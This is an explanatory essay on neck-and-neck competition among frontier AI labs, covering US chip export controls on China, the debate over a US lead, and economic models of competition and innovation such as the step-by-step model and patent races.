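# Neck-and-neck competition and innovation intensity among a few frontier AI firms

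## The question: close US leaders, Chinese followers and chip export controls

A small group of companies, called *frontier labs*, builds AI models at or close to the highest capability of the day. At the end of 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei named Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as possible further members, and put the number of US companies able to make frontier or near-frontier models at three to five. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), describes labs that swap places on the leaderboards every month. Economists call such firms *neck-and-neck*, or *level*, meaning that their technology is equally advanced and none has a lead to profit from.

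The best-known Chinese labs are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. They are behind the US leaders, but how far behind is disputed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, put the best US systems at least several months ahead in May 2026. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) placed the Chinese models "at or near the frontier" that July. A firm whose technology is behind the leader's is a *follower*, and a follower too far behind to overtake the leaders soon is a *distant rival*. Whether the Chinese labs turn out to be distant rivals or closer followers depends partly on the US government, which has tried since 2022 to keep them short of chips.

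### What the export controls restrict

An export control requires a company to get a government license before shipping a listed good to a listed destination or customer, and the government can refuse. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on AI chips. Its first broad rule came on 7 October 2022. According to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule covered advanced computing chips, computers and semiconductor manufacturing.

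That first rule had a loophole. Amodei told ChinaTalk that it limited the combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it communicates with other chips. Nvidia's H800 met the limit by communicating more slowly, and engineers soon found ways to train models despite this. A 2023 revision closed the loophole. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

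The US has since relaxed its controls on some chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China. The seller must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will total no more than half of its shipments to US customers. Officials still presume refusal for stronger chips. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Chinese government then discouraged its own labs from buying the H200 in order to steer demand towards Chinese chips.

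In November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules again, this time for rented chips, which Chinese companies can use to train models. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on controlled chips in South-East Asian data centres. The law had left this route open because it covered sales of chips but not remote access to them. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) in May had reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China too, but it concerned the supply of the chips themselves. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

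According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power, to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The January rule caps a single chip at just under 21,000 of these units, so the threshold equals roughly 570 chips of that size. For comparison, Amodei repeated an outside estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of various kinds at the start of 2025. The November rule also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US companies there.

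Export controls might leave fewer contenders at the frontier by limiting how many chips Chinese labs can get. Amodei expected smugglers to get some tens of thousands of chips into China whatever the rules, but a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a trade of that size is much harder to hide. Anthropic adds that a lab with more computing power can run more experiments and so find more improvements to its algorithms. On this view, a lab that is short of chips falls further behind over time. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A lab facing a shortage that large for several years might stop being a contender.

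Graylin and Rosenwasser answer that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and that the controls may have caused this by forcing Chinese companies to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. Anthropic agrees that the Chinese labs stayed close, but credits smuggled chips, rented chips and *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs) as well as the labs' talent.

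### Three meanings of "competition"

People on all sides of this debate use "competition" or "race" to mean at least three things: how many rivals there are, how close they are in technology, and how hard they compete on price. A small invented example shows that these need not rise or fall together.

Say that three labs sell access to their models. A and B are level, and C is two years behind. A and B each charge $10 for a given amount of work, which costs them $4 to provide. C sells a simpler model to customers who would never pay for the other two. Now change one thing at a time, starting from the same position each time:

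- **The number of rivals.** C shuts down. Three labs have become two, but A and B are still level and still charge $10, since none of their customers was thinking of leaving for C.
- **Closeness.** A makes a discovery that puts it a year ahead of B. All three labs are still in business, and as long as their customers' annual contracts run, the price is still $10.
- **Price rivalry.** A new piece of software lets customers switch between A and B in a minute. The two undercut each other until the price is $5. There are still three labs, with the same gaps between them.

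Economists call the last of these *product-market competition*, or how strongly rivalry for customers holds down prices and profits. *Concentration*, or how few firms hold the market or the technical lead, is closer to the first. The three often change together. For example, if A's lead lasts beyond the contracts, A will probably raise its price. But a claim such as "more competition speeds up AI" is ambiguous unless it's clear which of the three has changed.

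The case also contains two gaps, one between A and B and one between both of them and C. Export controls act on the gap to C. They reduce the number of labs only if C gives up, and they may have little effect on price competition, because a lab that is behind in technology can still compete hard on price. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download went from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market.

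### Effort, speed and care

Discussions of competition also confuse two things it might affect. *Innovation intensity* is the effort a firm puts into advancing its technology, which can be measured by its research spending, the computing power it gives to research or the rate of advances it can expect. *Speed of progress* is how fast the field's best models improve. If A and B both double their research budgets and spend the extra money on the same experiments, their effort doubles but progress hardly speeds up.

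Progress can also speed up in one place without much extra effort there, because knowledge leaks from elsewhere. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release in September 2024 showed other developers that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later.

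Care over safety, which covers testing, safeguards and the willingness to hold a model back, is also a separate matter. A lab might do as much research as it can and still test each new model for three months before release, or it might spend less on research and release each model the day it is finished. Much of the policy argument about China is mainly about care, and concerns speed only by implication.

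### The case for a long lead over China

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei argued that if the US and China are level at every stage, it is rational for both to keep pushing because the technology has so much economic and military value. Critics of US regulation can then object that it would let China jump ahead, and Amodei thought that objection correct. A country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding its adversary back. Export controls, unlike acceleration, don't use up the time that a careful developer needs. With a two-year lead, the US could perhaps spend six months of it making its own systems safe. Amodei acknowledged that the plan "may be futile".

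The US labs would need something to make them spend those six months on safety, because any lab that paused alone would lose ground to the other US labs, however far behind the Chinese labs were. Amodei's answer was legislation, since a US law can bind every US company, whereas no authority stands above both the US and China. In his account, much of the value of the lead over China is that it makes it politically possible to pass a law that slows all the US labs.

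Anthropic as a company took the same position in May 2026. It warned of a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race" with China and asked for tighter controls and action against distillation, which together might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic argued that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, private firms in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It hopes for a future in which a small number of labs, all American, lead at the frontier. Chhabra (2025) also recommended as large a lead as possible in testimony to a Senate committee.

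Amodei's emphasis has since shifted. In January 2026 he was still describing China as the country most likely to surpass the US in AI, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling on developers to improve their models more slowly, and wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still said that the US could slow down only so far as this left China no room to catch up, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), which draws on the Guardian in *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026).

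### The case that the race is at home

Other writers think the pressure comes from inside the US. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of lightly regulated technology companies racing for market share and investors' money. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public while its chief executive was asking for a slower pace. If Karpf is right, the US leaders would keep most of their motive to race even if a Chinese lab fell from six months behind to two years behind.

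Arbel and Tokson expect that without the idea of a race against China, "normal competitive pressures would continue to hold" and development would not stall, but labs would take more time over tests and safeguards, if only to avoid liability. This implies more care with fairly little change in speed. However, their prediction is about dropping the idea of a race, which is different from winning one by a wider margin.

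One could make the stronger claim that a longer lead over China would make the US labs race each other harder. This could happen if, as in Anthropic's hopeful scenario, Chinese firms no longer compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. The US labs would then have most of the world market to divide among themselves, and the larger market could justify more effort to win it. Economists have modelled and measured whether closely matched firms respond this way in other industries.

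### China as an excuse

Several critics say that "China will not slow down" is more an excuse than a reason. Arbel and Tokson call it a "convenient alibi" for labs that give safety a low priority. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies have used the argument. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions would leave US firms behind Chinese ones. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign website with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. Politicians use the argument too. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the US would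 lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium. Qi (2026) reported his remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Some of the critics doubt that China is racing, or at least that it is racing towards the same goal. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, ask how real the race is and compare the alarm over DeepSeek with that over Sputnik. Transformer notes that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread applications through the economy and never mentions superintelligence. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that China already requires a security assessment before any public release, and that developers had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025.

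Others accept that the US and China are competing but dispute what follows from it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts US computing power at ten times China's, a large enough advantage that the US could adopt safety rules and still stay ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises the *security dilemma*, in which one country takes a step for its own defence, another reads it as aggression, and both end up arming faster. If that applies here, a US attempt to extend its lead could make China try harder.

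Even if competition with China is only an excuse for the US labs to race, it could still affect their pace. Suppose the labs care only about each other, but Congress declines to restrain them because of China. If China then fell further behind, Congress could become willing to pass a law that slows the labs. The direct effect on the labs' incentives is a separate matter, and it raises two questions. When a distant rival falls further behind or drops out, do leaders who are level with each other race harder, less hard or just as hard? And if there were fewer leaders, would frontier AI advance faster or slower?

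## The step-by-step innovation model and the inverted-U

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that a firm pays for research only if it expects a period of high profits afterwards. Tough competition shortens or removes that period, which discourages research. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist already makes high profits, so an innovation mostly replaces one stream of profit with another. A firm in a competitive market earns little before it innovates, so it has more to gain. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) recounts the history of both arguments.

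In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) combined the two arguments in one model. They had found that patenting by British companies first rises and then falls as competition increases, a pattern called the *inverted-U* that no model at the time predicted. In the new model, competition leads level firms to do more research and followers to do less. The model simplifies an earlier one from *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000; final version 2001). Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who worked on both papers, shared half of the 2025 economics prize for their theory of growth through creative destruction (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025).

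### Two firms, one step apart or level

Two firms make the same product, and customers spend a fixed total on it, set to 1. Each step in a firm's technology divides its production cost by γ (gamma), the *step size*. With γ = 2, a firm that makes a unit for $8 will make it for $4 after its next step.

If one firm has taken that step and the other hasn't, the leader can charge $8, which its rival can't undercut without a loss, and take the whole market. Half of its revenue is then profit. In general, the leader's profit is π₁ = 1 − 1/γ, and the follower earns nothing.

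If the firms are level, their profit depends on how hard they compete on price. Two firms that undercut each other without restraint drive the price down to cost and earn nothing. Two firms that avoid undercutting altogether share the profit that a leader would have made. So a level firm's profit, π₀, is somewhere between zero and half of π₁. The paper's measure of competition is

Δ = (π₁ − π₀) / π₁

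which runs from 0.5 (no price rivalry between equals) to 1 (unrestrained price rivalry). Δ is also the share of a leader's profit that a level firm would gain by pulling ahead, and much of what follows comes from this double meaning. When equals compete harder on price, being equal pays less, but being ahead pays as much as before.

Δ covers only price rivalry, which is one of the three things people mean by "competition". The other two are the number of firms, which is always two in the model, and how close the firms are, which results from their research.

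Each firm chooses a *research intensity* n, its chance per unit of time of completing the next step, at a cost of n²/2, so doubling the chance quadruples the cost. A follower also has a chance h, the *copying rate*, of catching up by imitation at no cost. To keep the algebra manageable, Aghion and colleagues assume that the gap never exceeds one step. If the leader advances again, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology. A leader therefore has nothing to gain from more research and does none.

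### What each position is worth

A firm decides how much research to do by comparing the value of its present position with the value of the next one. Each value includes expected future profits as well as current ones.

A leader earns π₁ but may lose its lead if the follower catches up. A level firm earns π₀ and pays for its research. It may become the leader, or fall behind if its rival innovates first. A follower earns nothing and pays for its research, and may catch up by innovating or copying. The paper gives one equation for each position, setting the return on the position's value equal to current profit plus expected gains, minus expected losses and research costs.

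With research costs of n²/2, the best choice follows a simple rule: a firm's research intensity equals the gain in value that a success would bring. For the level firm this leads, if the interest rate is zero, to

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

The follower's research intensity doesn't appear in this formula, even though more research by the follower tends to shorten a lead. It drops out because a level firm faces a matching risk that its rival will pull ahead. In equilibrium, the leader's expected loss from being caught through the follower's research exactly equals the level firm's expected loss from being overtaken, so the two cancel when a level firm compares the positions. Only free copying still reduces the value of a lead.

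As Δ rises, n₀ rises too, because level firms have more competition to escape and so do more research. This is the *escape-competition effect*. A higher copying rate lowers n₀, because a lead that others can copy quickly is worth less. A positive interest rate would also lower n₀, because, like copying, it reduces the present value of a leader's future profits.

The follower's research intensity is

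n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

The follower's research intensity falls as n₀ rises, because the n₀ under the root adds less than the n₀ at the end subtracts. A follower does research to become level, and tougher competition makes that position less profitable, so the follower does less. This is the *Schumpeterian effect*. Catching up also gives the follower a chance to take the lead, and moving from level to leader is worth more when competition is tough. This chance makes the fall smaller but never reverses it. It also explains why a follower still does some research at Δ = 1, where it would earn nothing on becoming level.

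### From the two research intensities to total innovation

Over time the industry alternates between level and apart. It leaves the level state when either firm succeeds, which happens at the rate 2n₀, and it returns when the follower catches up, at the rate n₋₁ + h. If μ₀ is the long-run share of time that the industry spends level and μ₁ the share that it spends apart, then movements in the two directions must balance:

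2μ₀n₀ = μ₁(n₋₁ + h)

Total innovation, I, counts the steps that firms take in both states. Since the two shares add up to 1, the balance condition gives

I = 4n₀(n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

The formula also follows from the cycle between level and unlevel phases. On average, a level phase lasts 1/(2n₀) and a phase with one firm ahead lasts 1/(n₋₁ + h). Each cycle contains two steps, one by a level firm that breaks away and one by a follower that catches up. Dividing two by the average length of the cycle gives I.

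Only the step in which a level firm pulls ahead moves the frontier, because a follower that catches up learns what its rival already knew. Since that is one of the two steps, the frontier advances by I/2 steps per unit of time, and anything that raises I in this model also speeds up the frontier.

Tougher competition makes level firms break away sooner and followers take longer to catch up, so the industry spends less time level and more time in the state where competition discourages research. Aghion and colleagues call this the *composition effect*, and it can produce the inverted-U. The escape-competition effect dominates at low Δ because the industry is level often enough, but the Schumpeterian effect can dominate at high Δ because one firm is ahead so much of the time.

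In the formulas, I is highest when n₀ equals n₋₁ + h, and at that point the industry is level for exactly a third of the time. So more price competition raises innovation if two firms are level for more than a third of the time, and lowers it if they are level for less. The paper's verbal explanation describes the industry as level "most of the time" when competition is weak, but the threshold is lower than that suggests.

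### A worked example

With π₁ = 0.5 (so γ = 2), h = 0.3 and time measured in years, the formulas give the following results. Research spending is the two firms' long-run average, as a share of what customers spend on the product.

| Δ | Level firm's research, n₀ | Follower's research, n₋₁ | Share of time level | Research spending | Total innovation, I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.376 | 42% | 13% | 0.785 |
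| 0.725 | 0.603 | 0.303 | 33% | 15% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.238 | 27% | 17% | 0.790 |

This is a very shallow inverted-U. Its peak, at Δ ≈ 0.73, is only 2.4% above the value at Δ = 0.5 and 1.7% above the value at Δ = 1. Both firms change their behaviour a great deal, but the changes nearly cancel. As Δ goes from 0.5 to 1, the average level phase shrinks from 1.07 years to 0.67, while the average time to catch up grows from 1.48 years to 1.86.

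In this example, research spending rises by 26% between the lowest and the highest level of competition, but innovation rises by less than 1%. Tougher competition concentrates research in short, intense phases when the firms are neck and neck, and intense research is expensive because its cost rises with the square of the rate. An outsider who saw two firms raise their research budgets by a quarter would therefore be wrong to infer that the technology was advancing much faster.

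The shape also depends heavily on h. With π₁ still at 0.5, there is an inverted-U only if h is between about 0.14 and 0.47. With no copying (h = 0), innovation only falls as competition increases, from 0.758 to 0.686. With h = 0.5 it only rises, from 0.769 to 0.860, and with h = 1 it rises by more than 40%. The curve is therefore shallow mainly for the values of h that produce an inverted-U.

Gilbert, Riis and Riis (2017), in *Stepwise Innovation by an Oligopoly*, reach a similar result from different assumptions. In their model, a follower can't catch up without doing research, but its research costs less than the leader's. With two firms, the inverted-U appears only when this cost advantage is moderate. In one of their cases, innovation rises by about 5% as competition goes from low to medium, then levels off and declines. When followers have no cost advantage, innovation falls by about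 10% as competition goes from weak to strong.

It would be hard to measure h for AI labs, but the one-third rule can serve as a rough substitute. Arbel and Tokson describe the US leaders as swapping places on the leaderboards every month, so these firms seem to be close to level far more than a third of the time. That would put them on the rising side of the curve, where more price competition means more innovation. The rule applies only loosely here, since it holds for two firms and leaderboards don't measure production costs.

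The rule also describes a long-run average over many rounds of breaking away and catching up. If two firms are level today, tougher price competition first leads both to do more research. The Schumpeterian effect appears only once one of them has fallen behind. A forecast of how fast AI will advance over the next year or two should therefore give the escape-competition effect more weight than it has in the long-run curve.

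### Two further predictions

In the model, tougher competition widens the average gap between firms because level firms try harder to get ahead of each other and followers try less hard to catch up. In the example, one firm is ahead 58% of the time at Δ = 0.5 and 73% of the time at Δ = 1. The model has no exit, so it leaves out the possibility that competition narrows the gap by driving out the weakest firms and leaving survivors that are more alike.

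The other prediction compares industries. Where copying is easy, firms are neck-and-neck more often, and the rising part of the curve tends to be steeper. Aghion and colleagues prove that the peak is higher in such industries and comes at a higher level of competition. In the example, increasing h from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the peak from 0.804 to 0.829 and moves it from Δ ≈ 0.73 to Δ ≈ 0.88. The British patent data fit both predictions.

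### Leaders who keep innovating

In the 2005 model, the frontier does not advance while one firm is ahead, because the leader does no research. This describes AI poorly, since a lab with the best model keeps training its successor.

The 2001 model avoids this problem because Aghion and colleagues put no limit on the gap between the firms. A longer lead brings a higher profit, so leaders continue to do research. The two firms sell somewhat different products, and Aghion and colleagues measure competition by how readily customers would switch between them. A follower that succeeds catches up in a single jump, however far behind it was. They solve the model exactly for very large steps, approximately for very small ones and numerically for those in between. The main numerical version roughly matches the post-war US economy, with growth of 2% a year, research at 2.5% of national income and a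 step size of 1.135.

Growth in this model depends a good deal on how often the two firms are level. When they are, both try to advance the frontier, and each usually does more research than a leader would. Even if each did only as much research as a lone leader, the frontier would advance twice as fast. When steps are very small, each does almost exactly that much, and more competition always raises growth.

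Competition reduced growth, as in the falling half of the inverted-U, only in simulations with very large steps and copying that was not too easy. Aghion and colleagues considered such steps far too large to fit the facts about growth and research spending, so the case for the falling half is weaker than the case for the rising half. The falling half could still apply to AI, because the calibration describes an average industry and a new generation of models may be a much bigger step than is typical in one. The worked example above, where each step halves the cost, also has a large step by this standard.

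Aghion and colleagues also tried a version in which a follower finds it harder to catch up the further behind it is. This resembles the position of a lab that is short of chips and falls further behind over time, as Anthropic expects the Chinese labs to do. Followers do less research than in the basic version, while leaders and level firms do more because each extra step makes a lead harder to erase. Firms are level less often, and competition lowers growth in more cases.

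In another variant, a follower can copy only what the leader has put to use, so a leader may prefer to shelve an innovation. In the simulations, shelving is sometimes the better choice, but never for a firm whose latest innovation puts it only one step ahead. An AI lab might have a similar reason to keep a discovery to itself, since the release of o1 showed other developers that its approach worked.

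Griffith and Van Reenen describe two later versions of the 2005 model that relax other assumptions. Hashmi's version allows gaps of more than one step, and competition can then raise innovation, lower it or produce an inverted-U, depending on how close the firms are. In the version by Beneito and colleagues, tough competition can drive inefficient firms out of business, so followers do research to survive, which works against the Schumpeterian effect.

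### Copying by distillation

In the 2001 model, a little copying nearly always raises growth and a lot of copying always lowers it. Copying returns firms to the level state, where they do the most research, but makes every lead less valuable. The formulas of the 2005 model give the same pattern. With π₁ = 0.5 and Δ = 1, total innovation rises from 0.686 with no copying to 0.930 at h = 1, then falls to 0.765 at h = 2.

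For AI, the obvious counterpart to h is distillation. A measure that makes distillation harder would lower h, which could speed up or slow down progress at the frontier. If copying is already very easy, progress would speed up because leaders would gain more from staying ahead. If copying is only moderately easy, progress would slow down because followers would catch up less often. This assumes that the lab doing the copying would compete for the lead once it caught up.

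Distillation differs from copying in the step-by-step model, which gives the follower a free chance of catching up. In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) consider a follower that buys output from the leader's AI model at the market price and trains its own model on it. Copying therefore costs money, though less than getting the data elsewhere, and the copied model can't match the original, whatever the follower spends. The follower gets closer but needs research of its own to become level, so distillation is closer to the cheaper research that Gilbert and colleagues describe than to a free chance of catching up.

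How much the follower copies also depends on the leader's price. When Sen and colleagues assume that customers are spread evenly in how much they care about quality, copying first rises and then falls as that price increases. It falls because a follower facing an expensive leader can attract customers with a low price and doesn't need such a good model. In the step-by-step model, h is a fixed number that doesn't depend on prices. A price war among AI labs might change both Δ and h.

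### What else the model leaves out

The 2005 model has only two firms. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the performance gap between the top-ranked and tenth-ranked AI models shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. One company can have several models in the top ten, but this still looks more like competition among many firms than between two. Griffith and Van Reenen note that the follower could stand for a group of firms. That helps if there is a single leader, but not if two leaders are level and a third firm is far behind. Gilbert and colleagues extended the model to any number of firms and found that its predictions about price rivalry don't carry over to the number of rivals, so more firms can't simply be treated as more competition.

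The model also assumes that firms can always fund their research. In the worked example, two level firms at Δ = 1 earn nothing, yet each spends on research at a rate equal to 55% of a leader's profit, so they have to borrow the money or sell stakes to investors. Schumpeter thought that competition could also hurt innovation by leaving firms without funds. Griffith and Van Reenen point out that this argument assumes imperfect financial markets, since a firm with a profitable idea could otherwise borrow, but they don't pursue it for lack of space. The argument deserves more attention for AI labs that depend on investors. If investors lost patience with a lab in a price war, its research might fall just when the escape-competition effect should increase it. Financial pressure could also increase research. In an earlier version of their 2005 paper, Aghion and colleagues predicted that firms may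 innovate more under pressure from debt, especially when competition is weak.

In the step-by-step model, a firm can do more research by paying for it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models labs that have a fixed amount of computing power at any moment and must divide it between customers, safety work and research on more capable models. To do more of that research, a lab has to take chips away from customers or safety work.

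The step-by-step race also has no finish, so a follower always has another chance to catch the leader. Some people at the AI labs expect a point after which the leader can no longer be caught, and Gan models this as a commercial prize that a lab is more likely to win if it gets there earlier. Firms' incentives near such a prize may be very different from those in an endless series of equal steps. A follower might give up once it has too little time left to catch up, or two labs that are level might spend far more than any single step is worth.

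Finally, innovation in the step-by-step model only makes production cheaper. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all the labs stand to gain. Each lab considers only its own share of the risk it adds by going faster, so it goes faster than the labs would jointly choose. Innovation in the step-by-step model carries no such risk, so neither firm has a safety reason to want both to slow down.

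## What a distant follower does to close leaders in theory

The step-by-step model has only two firms, but frontier AI has several labs that are nearly level and others behind them. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the difference between what it can earn if it invests in research and what it would earn if it didn't. A follower's presence can change either amount for the leaders. They have more reason to do research if the follower reduces their profit from not innovating, and less reason if it reduces their profit from innovating successfully.

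### What a firm at the top has to gain

Arrow's *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares a monopolist's gain from an invention with the gain to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose customers buy 12 − p units a year at a price of p dollars, and a unit costs $8 to make. Competing producers charge $8 and make no profit, while a monopolist charges $10, sells two units and makes $4 a year. An invention then cuts the cost to $6 a unit. An inventor can charge competing producers a royalty of $2 on each of the four units they sell, or $8 a year. A monopolist with the same invention charges $9, sells three units and makes $9 a year. Since it was already making $4, it gains only $5.

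Economists call this the *replacement effect*, because the monopolist's new profit partly replaces its old one. If the invention cuts the cost to $2 instead, the inventor earns $25 and the monopolist gains $21. The $4 difference now equals the monopolist's entire old profit, which Arrow showed is the largest it can be.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in a monopolised industry. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens if an outsider can invent too. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) presents their argument as an auction for the invention. In the example, an outsider that wins the $6 technology charges just under $8, takes the whole market and earns $8 a year, while the old monopolist earns nothing. If the monopolist wins, it earns $9 a year. The monopolist would therefore pay up to $9 for each year's use of the invention, $1 more than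 the outsider would.

This is the *efficiency effect*. A single firm can earn more than two rivals combined, so the monopolist has more to lose from entry than the outsider has to gain. The effect disappears when the invention is so large that the old technology no longer limits the winner's price. With a cost of $2, the winner earns $25 whether it is the monopolist or the outsider. Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that a patent's owner can sell it, in which case the firm that is better at research wins. Vickers replied that antitrust law would probably block most sales that created a monopoly.

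Jennifer Reinganum raised a different objection in 1983. In her model, nobody knows when a firm will succeed, and the monopolist keeps its existing profit until one does, so working faster ends that profit sooner. An outsider has no existing profit to lose, so it does more research than the monopolist if the invention is large enough. Gilbert and Newbery answered that their result depended less on certainty than on letting the monopolist commit first. Vickers concluded that both assumptions matter. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* later combined uncertainty with a monopolist that commits first, and found that the monopolist invests more than any outsider as long as entry into the race is free.

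Which effect is stronger depends largely on how safe the leader's present profit is. If no rival is likely to succeed soon, the leader can keep its profit without innovating, so the replacement effect weakens its incentive to do research. If a rival is about to succeed, the leader will lose that profit anyway, so it compares what it would earn by winning with what it would earn by losing. A level rival threatens present profit much more than a distant follower does, so two level leaders have a strong reason to do research even if nobody is behind them.

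Close leaders may also be bad at keeping a follower out. In one of Vickers's examples, firms choose how much to produce, and a patent would let one more firm enter with the same costs as the others. For instance, a monopolist might earn 36, two firms 16 each and three firms 9 each. The monopolist would lose 20 if a second firm entered, so it would be willing to outbid the entrant, which would earn only 16. If two firms were already in the market, each would lose 7 from a third firm's entry, while the entrant would earn 9. The two could outbid the entrant together, since their combined loss would be 14, but each would rather the other paid. This weakens the idea that close leaders race to hold off a third firm.

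### Why effort peaks when rivals are close

Those models compare winning with losing but leave out how effort changes as one firm gets ahead. Economists studied this in the 1980s with models of *patent races*, in which the first firm to finish takes the prize.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues began with an extreme case in which two firms race, each firm's chance of discovery depends only on how long it has been working, and neither can speed up. If both would lose money by staying to the end, a firm that starts a day late gives up at once, because both can foresee that the early firm will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. They call this *ε-preemption*, where ε (epsilon) stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

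The result changes if the late firm can jump ahead. In another of their models, a firm can take one step in each period or pay more than twice as much to take two. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after the period ends. For example, let the prize be worth 110, one step cost 4 and two steps cost 10:

- **Level.** Both firms take two steps per period, provided that the finish is not too far away.
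- **One step apart.** If the leader has three steps left, it takes two of them with a probability of 78% and one otherwise. The follower gives up with a probability of 96% and otherwise takes two steps.
- **Two or more steps apart.** The follower gives up, and the leader slows to one step per period.

The frontier advances half as fast once the follower gives up. When the firms are close, the leader has to keep making some effort, because otherwise the follower would catch up before the leader noticed. But as the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks to zero, even a follower one step behind always gives up. AI labs often keep their strongest models private for a time, so a lab can't be sure how large its lead is. This uncertainty should keep both leaders and followers working harder than the theory predicts for rivals who can see each other's progress clearly.

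Vickers describes a model that he and Christopher Harris published in 1985, in which firms take turns and there is no uncertainty. In that model, how far behind a follower must fall before it gives up depends on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how good it is at research. A lab that expects more from the prize, or has a government behind it, might therefore continue when an ordinary company equally far behind would stop.

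Followers also continue more often when research is uncertain, since the leader may be unlucky. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort increases as the gap shrinks. Vickers's thesis describes a similar model as a tug-of-war, in which a firm wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead. Once one firm has a lead, both reduce their efforts markedly, but neither stops.

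Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a race with two equally difficult stages. If the prize is worth 1, the interest rate is 10% a year, and a firm with a chance p per year of completing its stage pays p²/2 for research, their equations give a p of 0.35 for each firm while both are in the first stage. When one completes it, the leader's p rises to 0.47 and the follower's falls to 0.25. If the follower catches up, p jumps to 0.70 for both, because the former leader has more to lose than before, the follower has more to win, and each responds to the other's extra effort.

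If the follower drops out while it is a stage behind, the leader's p falls from 0.47 to 0.36. Grossman and Shapiro call this the *diminished rivalry effect*. It works against the *pure progress effect*, which makes a firm speed up as it gets closer to the prize. In the example the two effects nearly cancel, since a leader alone in the second stage works about as hard as each firm did at the start. In their simulations, a leader whose follower had dropped out was more likely to work harder than at the start if interest rates were high.

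Laboratory experiments have partly confirmed these predictions. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players made the most effort, while *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* found only limited support for Harris and Vickers's theory.

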